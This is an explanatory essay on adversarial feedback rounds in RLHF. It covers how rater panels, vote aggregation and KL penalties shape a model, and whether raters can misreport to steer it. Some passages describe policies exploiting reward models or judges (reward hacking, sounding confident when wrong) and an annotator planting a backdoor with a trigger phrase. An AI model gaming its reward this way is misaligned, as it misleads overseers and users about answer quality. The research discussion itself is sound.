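# Adversarial feedback rounds in the last stage of AI training: fitting the raters or serving people

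## Feedback rounds and the three kinds of adversary

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a vast body of writing (pretraining). They then fine-tune it on example answers so that it responds to requests in a usable form. Many add a further stage, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people, or AI models standing in for them, compare the model's answers, and training shifts the model toward the answers they prefer.

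The last stage of AI training tends to run in cycles. The model answers some prompts, evaluators judge the answers, developers train the model on the judgments, and the adjusted model answers again. Each cycle is a feedback round, and its evaluators, whether people or AI judges, are its panel. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability.

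A feedback round is adversarial when somebody chooses the panel, or the feedback it gives, to be hard on the model, to push it in a direction or to find its faults. There is no single standard procedure called an "adversarial feedback round", and no published experiment seems to have used an adversarially selected human panel in the last stage of training and then followed the effects through to users. Any conclusion about the procedure as a whole is therefore an inference from studies of its parts: who the raters are, what happens when some of them misreport, what repeated rounds do, and how testers and AI critics change a model.

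### One round, step by step

A round starts with prompts and candidate answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and about 40 contractors judged the answers. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise votes. At Meta, according to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote the prompts themselves, picked the better of two answers from two versions of the model, and marked on a four-step scale how much better it was. Meta gathered more than a million of these votes.

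Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the answer a rater votes for only has to be better than the alternatives shown, so it may be wrong too.

People cannot score the enormous number of answers that a model produces during training, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the panel's votes. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. The policy then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The policy is therefore trained on predicted votes in this step, and the score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the developers want. Some teams skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the panel's actual votes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) classes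 DPO as a one-stage method.

Training produces a series of checkpoints, and someone has to choose which one to release. In *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) released the checkpoint from iteration 29 of the final stage. The scores used to choose a checkpoint shape the released model, even if they were never used in training.

The round then repeats with new votes. As Llama 2 improved, its answers became less like those its reward model had been trained on, and a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar answers. Meta therefore collected votes on the latest model's output before each new round of tuning, and went through five successive versions. For the next generation, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that in production the pipeline is "rarely a single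 pass". Training too hard on a proxy reward can raise the score while real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

The panel can also be far removed from the training. Chang and colleagues took their prompts from a public dataset and their scores from an openly released reward model, and commissioned no human votes. Lambert notes that it is unknown how much the newest commercial models rely on human votes and how much on AI votes.

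### From votes to scores, and from scores to a policy

The standard bridge from votes to scores is a formula that Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, traces to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r_A and r_B are their scores, exp is the exponential function, and P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater votes for A. This probability is one half when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when A leads by two. Training the reward model means searching for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

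Two features of the formula matter for adversarial panels. First, it uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing. (Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero by convention at the average score of their labelers' own demonstrations.) Second, it gives each answer a single score for the whole panel, with no record of who voted. If 70 raters in 100 favour A, the fitted gap is the logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85 in A's favour, and the formula treats the other 30 as noise. If only 30 in a different panel of 100 favour A, the gap for the same answers is 0.85 the other way.

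The next step turns scores into behaviour. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives the usual objective, expected reward minus beta times KL:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression, x is a prompt, y is an answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. π is the policy being trained, and E is the average over prompts and over the answers π gives. The reference policy, π_ref, is normally the model as it stood before this training began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over the answers π gives, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for the answer to π_ref's. It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as π gives more probability to answers that are unlikely under π_ref. The positive number β sets the weight on this divergence, and the whole second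 term is the KL penalty.

The policy that maximises the objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the reference model gives them equal odds, and the panel splits 70 to 30 in favour of A. With β = 1, the trained policy gives A 70% of the time, matching the votes. With β = 0.5 it gives A 84% of the time, and with β = 0.1 the odds are about 4,800 to 1. Real training stops short of this ideal solution, but a weak penalty (small β) still turns a majority on the panel into something close to a fixed rule, so whoever picks the panel does not need a large majority to get this effect.

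The penalty also restrains the model less than it appears to. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that β was 0.001 in the first reinforcement-learning stage and that the developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. When the reference is updated like this, the penalty limits how fast the model changes more than how far it moves in total. The same is true across feedback rounds when each round uses the previous round's model as its reference.

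DPO has the same problems. It works through the same algebra in reverse, using the policy's own shift in log-probability as the score, and it also assumes that each answer has a single score.

Even an honest and tireless panel loses information, because a vote records which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove that in a stylised model of training, unlimited error-free votes can still leave the policy far from the best one available. In their simplest example, standard RLHF fails to select the way of answering with the highest total value, which never ranks first on any single query. Meta's four-step scale recovers some of the information about strength, since Llama 2's reward models learned to score answers further apart when annotators had marked a clear winner.

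### Why the last round matters

Chang and colleagues train their model in eight consecutive stages: fine-tuning on examples, reasoning, coding, instruction following, three kinds of agent work, and finally RLHF. They note that this order does not protect earlier gains, because every later stage updates the same parameters. The five stages after the third may therefore weaken or remove a bad habit the model learned there. No later training corrects a habit learned in the last stage, so the model is released with it, though the developer can put filters around the model or do better with the next one.

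Developers nevertheless put the most gameable reward last, to shorten the time in which the policy can exploit it. A program can check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code, which leaves the policy little room to score well without doing the work, but only a judge can score open-ended quality, and the policy can exploit the judge's weaknesses. DeepSeek reasoned along similar lines and used preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second reinforcement-learning stage, having found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking, where scores rise without the quality they are meant to measure. The drawback of this order is that no later stage can undo the damage.

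The amount of damage seems to depend on fairly mundane choices. When Chang and colleagues ran the last stage on unfiltered prompts, coding and instruction following got noticeably worse. After they removed the degenerate examples, the benchmarks they monitored moved by at most 1.3 points.

Not every model ends its training with a feedback round. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this part of training, places preference tuning before reinforcement learning and says that reasoning and agent work often skips preference tuning. It concludes that the stage "shapes taste well and correctness poorly". A panel in the final round is therefore mostly a risk to how a model talks, advises and refuses, and less to whether its code runs.

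### Three meanings of "adversarial"

A developer might pick raters for severity. Such raters vote honestly but are hard to please. The nearest documented case is OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT, which favoured labelers who were good at spotting potentially harmful output. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater who marks every answer down by the same amount casts the same votes as a lenient one, because the deduction cancels in r_B − r_A. Severity affects the policy only when it is uneven, for example when raters are harsher on overconfidence than on dullness. The policy then learns the raters' particular dislikes. With absolute labels, such as the "safe" or "unsafe" marks on single answers that DeepSeek used to train its safety reward model, a stricter labeler does shift the threshold between the two.

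Other raters want to steer the model, and will vote against their own judgment if that brings the final policy closer to their aims. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, model this formally. Each labeler has a private reward function, may vote according to a different one, and cares about the resulting policy. In their worst-case example, a single labeler gains great influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature that matters to no one, including that labeler. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a cruder attack, in which an annotator plants a back door by voting for harmful behaviour whenever a certain trigger phrase appears.

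A tester who searches for faults changes the material that comes up for a vote, but can have ordinary tastes and vote honestly. Meta told Llama 2's safety annotators to concentrate on adversarial prompts, and they then chose between two answers like the other annotators. An AI system can also do the searching, and it can target the reward model instead of the policy. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) presents a method that finds poor answers that reward models score highly, such as text with no punctuation or with random words in the middle, and adds them to the training data as rejected answers.

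In the notation above, severe raters supply a different r, steering raters cast votes that misreport their r, and testers change which x and y the panel compares. Red-teaming (organised attempts to make a model misbehave) can repair a reward model by widening the search for faults, but hostile votes corrupt it, so good results from red-teaming don't justify using a panel of hostile voters.

These roles are easy to confuse because one person can fill several of them. Llama 2's annotators both wrote the prompts and voted on the responses, and Lambert lists whether the same person should do both as an open question. Someone hired by a company to attack a model is probably also a rater with unusual tastes, because of how they were selected.

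### Three things a round can aim at

The panel's approval is the rate at which the people or AI judges who supplied the training votes prefer the model's answers. Feedback rounds optimise this rate most directly. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of human values. The labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

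A hidden judge is an evaluator whose identity, criteria or scores are kept from the model during training. Chang and colleagues used one reward model in the last stage of training, then tested the result with a different AI judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The win rate against an older GPT-4 model rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. So approval can carry over to a judge that was not used in training. This may be because the answers improved or because the two judges have similar preferences, and the win rate alone does not show which. A judge is no longer fully hidden once developers use its scores to choose checkpoints. A held-out panel is a set of evaluators whose judgments are used only for testing, not for training or choosing checkpoints.

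Robust human preference is approval that holds with fresh raters, across groups of users, and after people have checked the answer. Each condition addresses a known weakness of votes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a label can record the rater's state under particular working conditions instead of a stable judgment of quality. If a whole workforce shares those conditions, more votes from it will not help. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators short of time may rely on surface features, and that when an answer has both strengths and weaknesses, they judge it by whichever stands out. Checking the answer partly closes the gap between what is good and what people rate as good. Casper and colleagues observe that a policy can exploit this gap because reward models learn from approval, for instance by sounding confident when it is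 wrong.

InstructGPT offers an early test of the condition about fresh raters. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second set of labelers who had produced no training data and had not gone through the screening. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, at about the same rate as the original labelers did. That is encouraging, but the new labelers came from the same vendors, and the researchers said that broader groups of users still needed study.

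## How the choice of raters changes what the model learns

Both sets of InstructGPT labelers came from the same vendors, so their agreement doesn't show what happens when raters' preferences differ from those of the people who use the model. In that case, training can push the model toward answers that most users like less, even if every rater reports a sincere preference.

### Two groups and two answers

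In this invented example, people in group P prefer a model's concise answer to its thorough one 80% of the time, and people in group Q prefer it 30% of the time. The model's users are 70% P and 30% Q, so the concise answer would get 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% of their votes. The developer wants demanding readers and finds most of them in Q, so it recruits a panel that is 20% P and 80% Q. The concise answer gets only 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40% of that panel's votes.

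Raters often have these preferences, though the numbers in the example are made up. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, used GPT-4o to infer the reasons behind 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Thoroughness was among the inferred reasons for 39% of the votes, and conciseness for 15%.

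Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the fitted reward gap between the two answers is the logarithm of the vote odds. The gap in favour of the concise answer is ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 with a panel that mirrors the users and ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41 with the panel made up mostly of Q. Suppose the starting policy gives each answer half the time and β is 0.1. The ideal trained policy multiplies the odds of a concise answer by exp(gap/β), which is about 490 with the representative panel and about 0.017 with the other. The model therefore answers concisely 99.8% of the time with the first panel and 1.7% with the second, so a 25-point difference in votes produces a 98-point difference in behaviour.

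One measure of the effect on users is the chance that a random user prefers the answer the model gives to the one it doesn't. Before training, this is 50%. Training with the representative panel raises it to 65%. Training with the panel dominated by Q lowers it to about 35.5%, so in that case the developer would have served its users better by skipping this stage. With the panel dominated by Q, approval falls to 21% in group P and rises to 69% in group Q.

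The same calculation for other panels, still with β = 0.1, gives:

| Share of P on the panel | Votes for the concise answer | Concise answers after training | Users' approval | Panel's approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% (same as users) | 65% | 99.8% | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 61.4% | 53.8% |
| 45% | 52.5% | 73% | 56.9% | 51.2% |
| 35% | 47.5% | 27% | 43.1% | 51.2% |
| 20% | 40% | 1.7% | 35.5% | 59.7% |

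The panel's own approval ends above 50% in every row, so a developer who tests the new model on the panel that trained it will see an improvement even in the two rows where users are worse off.

The table also shows that a panel doesn't have to match the users exactly. A panel split evenly between the groups under-represents P by 20 points, but this lowers users' approval by less than four points. Problems start near 40% P, where the panel's vote is tied. Going from 45% to 35% P shifts the model from mostly concise to mostly thorough. An unrepresentative panel therefore does the most harm on questions where the groups have opposite preferences and the total vote is close. The developer can't identify those questions from the vote totals alone, because a total of 40% could come from two groups that disagree or from one lukewarm group.

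### Why training exaggerates a majority

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the general rule for two competing answers:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

This is the ideal policy's formula written in terms of vote shares, where p is the share of raters who prefer answer y. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes the exponent between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, if raters split 80–20, the policy gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

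*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) considers the limiting case of no penalty, in which a 51–49 split makes the model give the majority's answer every time. With a penalty, the effect of this split depends heavily on β. By the formula, the model gives the majority's answer 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01.

Whether this exaggeration is harmful depends on why the raters disagree. It is useful if the minority votes are slips and random clicks. Suppose that 30% of the representative panel click at random. The vote for the concise answer falls from 65% to 60.5%, but the trained model still answers concisely 98.6% of the time, so the random clicks have hardly any effect. Slocum and colleagues concede this point about their own training data, in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, probably in large part through random error. But if the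 minority has different tastes, the exaggeration almost entirely removes those tastes from the model's behaviour.

Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the KL penalty into two terms, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the policy close to its reference. With the right weights, the model's answers match the raters' vote shares, which limits the damage from a badly chosen panel. In the example, a model trained on the panel dominated by Q would give concise answers 40% of the time, and users' approval would be 47% instead of 35.5%. That is still below the initial 50%, because the method matches the panel's preferences even when they differ from the users'.

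### How far real groups differ

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to chat with two anonymous models side by side and pick a winner. Age mattered most. Among 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, against 1.5 places for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the overall winner and also came top with the older groups in both countries, so a strong enough favourite can survive a change of panel. (The three researchers work for Prolific, which recruits participants for studies like this one and has a commercial interest in the importance of sampling.)

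*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests how training on different groups' judgments changes a model, which rankings of finished models don't show. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales, then used DPO to fine-tune seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were about 5 points higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and nearly 5 points higher for models trained on White raters' ratings than for those trained on Black raters'. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring and agreed with human experts 85% of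 the time.

These effects are real but far smaller than the 98-point swing in the example, probably for three reasons. First, the example puts P and Q on opposite sides of a single question, whereas Ali and colleagues averaged over many prompts, and the groups presumably wanted much the same thing on many of them. Second, raters within each group disagreed with one another a great deal. Third, the formula describes an optimum that ordinary fine-tuning may not reach. An average shift of 4 or 5 points could still hide a complete reversal on a handful of contested prompts. The example is best read as an illustration of the mechanism and an upper limit on its size.

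A developer can also lose the benefit of a varied panel when combining its ratings. Ali and colleagues compared ways of combining ratings when raters disagreed, as they did on 85% of the answers. Keeping every rating cut the toxicity score by 0.242, majority voting by 0.158, and keeping only unanimous ratings by 0.039. The result for unanimous ratings may largely reflect a shortage of data, since so few answers got them. Having less data doesn't obviously explain the weaker result for majority voting, though, because averaging the ratings also leaves one label per answer and cut the score by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating.

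### Answers with no preference behind them

P and Q know what they like, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many raters don't, and that developers should check for this before deciding whose preferences to count. When two raters reliably disagree, the developer must decide how to weigh their different preferences. But a rater who gives the same answer 10 points one time and 100 another may have no preference to weigh. Survey researchers call such a response a non-attitude, meaning that the person gave it only because somebody asked. Constructed preferences fall between stable preferences and non-attitudes, and people form them on the spot from whatever happens to stand out.

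Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains 100 annotators' ratings of how harmful various prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used a text-similarity model to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 were.

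The researchers then examined 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the prompt, answer and model were identical. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, 4 to be signs of confusion or careless reading, and 1 to be a real but unsettled view. One annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find balanced one day and evasive the next. Because the researchers picked these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among votes in general.

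For the harm ratings, the researchers needed a measure that didn't depend on repeated items. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same size from that annotator's other ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the theme has no visible effect on the person's ratings, and a lower ratio means the person rates more consistently. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. The paper's headline figure comes from simulations with panels of five, where filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix instead reports counts of 17 flipped prompts with only the more consistent annotators and 11 with only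 the less consistent ones.

The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half should move the overall mean by only about half as much, although the paper's summary presents the full 13 points as the shift that filtering causes. The link between steadiness and strictness may also come partly from the way the researchers measured steadiness. An annotator who carefully separates mild prompts from grave ones within a theme will get a high ratio, while one who marks everything in the theme as extremely harmful will get a low one.

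A developer who screens annotators for consistency by this measure also selects a stricter panel, even without intending to. The developer can't easily correct for this at recruitment, because demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train reward models on the filtered data, so it is unknown whether filtering would improve them.

### Raters under shared strain

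Raters' working conditions could also bias their judgments. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesizes that people who label distressing material for long periods come to favour answers that validate feelings at once and leave practical advice for later. The paper proposes a way to test this but reports no measured effect.

Its argument about scale is that if a fraction f of the votes comes from raters under strain, and strain moves their preferences by δ, the panel's average vote moves by f × δ. With illustrative values of f = 20% and δ = 15 points, an even split becomes 53–47, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. At β = 0.1, the formula from the two-group example implies that a model trained on this gap gives the favoured answer 77% of the time.

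Collecting more votes from the same workforce wouldn't remove a bias that its raters share. Raters who work under the same conditions also tend to vote alike, so their votes carry less information than the same number of independent votes. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within a group is 0.1, their votes carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. Testing the model on held-out raters from the same workforce wouldn't expose the bias either, because they would share it.

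The proposed pilot would compare three successive checkpoints of Tulu 3 8B, a publicly available model, on 200 prompts about loss, loneliness, neutral matters and borderline safety questions. It would check whether the paper's measures of emotional style are reliable and detect differences between checkpoints, but it couldn't show that strained raters caused any difference. The most direct test would track whether a rater favours validating answers more as exposure to distressing content increases, but researchers would need companies' private records to run it. The existing evidence of strain comes mostly from people who moderate content or label it for safety, and little comes from people who rank answers. The hypothesis is plausible, but nobody knows whether the effect exists or how large it is.

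### When a selected panel is the right one

However, users' votes aren't always the right target, and a developer may have good reason to choose raters who don't represent its users. Patients may well prefer a clear, reassuring answer that gets a dose wrong, and a representative panel would teach the model to write such answers, so doctors should judge medical answers instead.

Expertise seems to help much less when the expert only gives a quick verdict. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers marked the errors in a first pass. A separate group of medical experts and a group of fact-checkers then reviewed the disputed passages. Individual first-pass annotators had caught only about a fifth of the errors, and the share was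 low in all three groups, including the medical professionals.

Overall impressions were even worse. Among short answers with an error in every section, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate". A vote in a feedback round is normally an overall impression, so a panel of doctors who vote quickly may add little accuracy. Medical experts were more useful when they reviewed a specific passage with other people's comments in front of them. In 35% of their initial judgments, made before they read the comments, they found a major error that at least one earlier annotator or the AI judge had missed. Two experts who reviewed the same passage still disagreed 19% of the time.

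The choice of experts on a panel can also matter as much as the mix of P and Q. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to mental-health prompts after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Their agreement was poor on all eight criteria, and it was worse for answers about suicidal thoughts than for answers about attention-deficit disorder, where the stakes were lower.

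The psychiatrist who put safety first gave the highest marks, averaging 4.19 out of 5, because an answer that avoided direct harm generally passed. The strictest psychiatrist, who averaged 3.64, cared most about cultural context and gave 92% of the answers a 2 for how well they stated the AI's limits, reserving high marks for those that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI. In pairwise training, the 2s would cancel out, and the model would mainly learn to add the reminder. Three psychiatrists can't represent the whole profession, but the study shows that a developer who hires safety-minded experts still has to decide which idea of safety the model should learn.

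Choosing severe raters makes most sense when an answer could hurt someone other than the user or do irreversible harm. User approval is then the wrong thing to maximise, so the raters don't need to be representative of users. Writing the standard down and having raters label single answers against it helps, because other people can then inspect and dispute the threshold, which would otherwise depend on who was hired. These reasons don't justify letting the same raters settle length, tone or political emphasis. A developer can ask doctors whether a dose is right and ask a representative group of users which correct answer they find clearer.

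In the two-group example, the panel dominated by Q may be the better guide if the thorough answer warns about a dangerous drug interaction that the concise answer leaves out. In that case, users' approval may have fallen to 35.5% because they didn't know about the interaction. The developer can find out by telling people in group P what the concise answer omits and asking them again. If most of them switch to the thorough answer, the panel anticipated what users prefer once they have checked the answer, but if they still want the concise one, the panel has substituted its own taste for theirs.

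## Raters who misreport to steer the model

Unlike the people in group Q, who voted for the answers they liked, a strategic rater votes for whichever answer will push the finished model in the direction the rater wants, even if it is the worse of the two. Someone who wants a model to stop recommending a certain medicine might vote against every answer that mentions it, including the good ones.

To steer the model effectively by misreporting, a rater has to know or guess the rule the developer uses to combine votes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand that rule. Research on such raters is mostly theory about what they could achieve, with few records of what real annotators have done.

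### How a false report pays

Kleine Buening and colleagues describe each answer by a list of features, which could include accuracy, length or warmth. Each of k labelers weights every feature, and a labeler's reward from an answer is the weighted sum of its features. Labelers vote on fixed pairs of answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities, calculated from either their true weights or false ones. The developer wants the highest average reward across labelers, which economists call social welfare. A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can raise their own expected reward by voting with false weights, whatever the other labelers do.

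A small case from their proofs shows why maximising the average isn't strategyproof. Labeler 1 cares only about feature 1 and labeler 2 only about feature 2, each with weight 1. Answer A has half a unit of both features, and answer B has three quarters of a unit of feature 1 and nothing else. A's average reward is 0.5 and B's is 0.375, so the method picks A and labeler 1 gets 0.5. Now labeler 1 pretends to dislike feature 2, with a weight of −1. A's average drops to 0.25, the method picks B, and labeler 1 gets 0.75. (A similar trick works against methods that maximise the reward of the worst-off labeler.)

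A labeler who lies can reduce total welfare by far more than they gain. In a version of the paper's worst case with five labelers and round numbers, four want accuracy, with weight 1 each, and the fifth wants mentions of a certain brand. Answer A has one unit of accuracy. Answer B has no accuracy, 0.01 units of brand mentions, and one unit of something nobody cares about, such as semicolons. If everyone is honest, A wins by 4 to 0.01. If the fifth labeler claims to love semicolons with a weight slightly above 4, B wins. Total welfare then falls from 4 to 0.01, while the liar gains only 0.01.

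The fifth labeler lies about semicolons because lying about the brand wouldn't be enough. B mentions the brand so rarely that the labeler would have to claim a weight of about 400, and the formal model caps the size of weights. The example also requires the honest labelers' weights to be well below that cap, so that one extreme claim can match all of theirs combined.

### The mean, the median and pooled votes

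Suppose five raters weight directness at 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1. The mean is 0.6, so a method that averages the weights makes the model as direct as it can. If the last rater reports −6 instead, the mean becomes −0.4 and the model turns evasive, although four of the five raters want it to be direct. Any report below −4 would make the mean negative. The median, the middle value when the weights are put in order, is 1 in both cases.

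Raters vote rather than report numbers, so a rater exaggerates by voting more consistently. When two answers differ only by one unit of directness, a rater with a weight of −1 votes for the less direct one 73% of the time, and a rater with a weight of −6 does so 99.8% of the time.

Exaggeration matters less for ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's votes. If all five raters vote equally often, the direct answer gets 63.9% of the pooled votes when the last rater is honest and 58.5% when that rater exaggerates. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy gives the direct answer 99.7% of the time in the honest case and 96.9% in the exaggerated one. The semicolon example therefore mainly shows a risk of methods that estimate each rater's weights separately and then add them up. Developers might adopt such a method to account for how strongly a minority feels, but it would also reward raters who overstate their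 feelings.

Pooling doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that under pooled Bradley–Terry training a rater always gains by voting as if their preferences were stronger, and that more exaggeration always helps more. The gain is largest in close votes. On a 40-person panel like InstructGPT's, a rater who goes from favouring an answer 60% of the time to favouring it every time adds one percentage point to that answer's share of the vote. That can turn a tie into a 51–49 split, which is enough at β = 0.1 for the policy to give the answer 60% of the time.

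If every rater always votes for the side they prefer, nobody has room to exaggerate, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training is then strategyproof. But their proof treats the model's job as a series of choices between two answers, drawn from the same questions as the training votes. A real model picks from a vast number of answers, and its reward model has to generalise from the pairs that people saw. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* compares the result to a Borda count, an election rule that scores each candidate by how well it does against all the others. Under such a rule, a rater can help a favourite by voting against its strongest rival, even when that rival is paired with an answer the rater thinks is worse.

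### Why a strategyproof method can do badly

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method does very badly in some cases, even with unlimited votes. With k labelers, on a scale where a labeler's favourite answer is worth 1, the method's average welfare can fall short of the best possible by at least (k − 1)/k. It can also be no more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, which is 20% with five labelers and 2.5% with 40.

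The proof represents any election as a training problem with one prompt and one possible answer for each candidate. Each answer has its own feature, so linear weights can express any ranking. Each labeler values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and everything else at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. But by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, a rule that picks a single winner from three or more possible winners can be strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter always gets their first choice.

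Suppose the dictator's favourite answer is worthless to the other four labelers, who all love the answer the dictator ranks second. The favourite then has a total value of 1, while the second answer has almost 5. A method can avoid dictatorship by always choosing between the same two answers, but then it fails whenever everybody finds both worthless. Choosing at random doesn't help much either, because a later theorem by Gibbard limits strategyproof lotteries to mixtures of dictatorships and two-answer rules. These mixtures do badly when every labeler has a different favourite and all of them share a second choice.

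These preferences are contrived, and real ones seem to lead to smaller welfare losses. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied a strategyproof rule called random dictatorship, which answers each question the way a randomly chosen rater would want. They prove that the rule can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. They then fitted linear preferences to people's choices in four datasets, including one of 2,387 annotators' votes on language-model answers. In each dataset, the rule lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare. Some annotators still ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The researchers calculated these results from the fitted preferences and didn't train a language model with the rule.

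### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues respond to their impossibility result by adding an assumption and accepting a method that is only approximately strategyproof. The method estimates each labeler's weights separately, with a margin of error, and then takes the median weight for each feature. The margins of error allow many possible medians, so the method picks the policy with the highest worst-case welfare across them, which is why its name includes the word "pessimistic".

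The extra assumption is that a policy can turn each feature up or down without affecting the others. The policy then sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and its minimum if the median is negative. A rater who wants more directness has nothing to gain if the median weight on directness is already positive. If the median is negative, the rater's own weight is already above it, so reporting a higher one doesn't move the median. Raters therefore never gain by lying when the method uses their exact reported weights. When the weights are estimated from n votes per rater on d features, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), if each rater's pairs cover the whole range of policies that could result.

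The assumption looks doubtful for language models. Conciseness and thoroughness, the two qualities that divided P and Q, are hard to adjust independently.

The guarantee on welfare also requires many labelers and many votes from each. With d features, k labelers and n votes per labeler, the shortfall is at most √(d/k) plus k√(d/n), leaving out constants and logarithms. The second term also depends on how well the pairs cover the best policy. Adding labelers shrinks the first term but increases the second. To keep the second from growing when the panel doubles, each labeler has to cast four times as many votes, so the developer needs eight times as many in total. The first term can also be large, because language models typically represent text with thousands of features and a panel may have only a few dozen people. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove theorems about the method but don't test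 it on a language model, and the guarantee may well be too loose to be useful for one.

### When the minority means it

Suppose the fifth rater's −6 is sincere. The four others mildly enjoy blunt answers, and this one finds them seriously distressing. Making the model blunt has a total value of 4 − 6 = −2, so the mean gives the right decision and the median gives the wrong one. The median resists a false −6 because it ignores how far a report lies from the middle, so it also ignores the size of a sincere one.

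Hiring more raters won't fix this, because the welfare guarantee for the pessimistic median relies on the median approaching the mean as the panel grows. Kleine Buening and colleagues state this convergence for a broad class of distributions, but it holds only if the population's median and mean are the same. If 80% of people weight a feature at 1 and 20% weight it at −6, the median stays at 1 and the mean stays at −0.4, however large the panel is.

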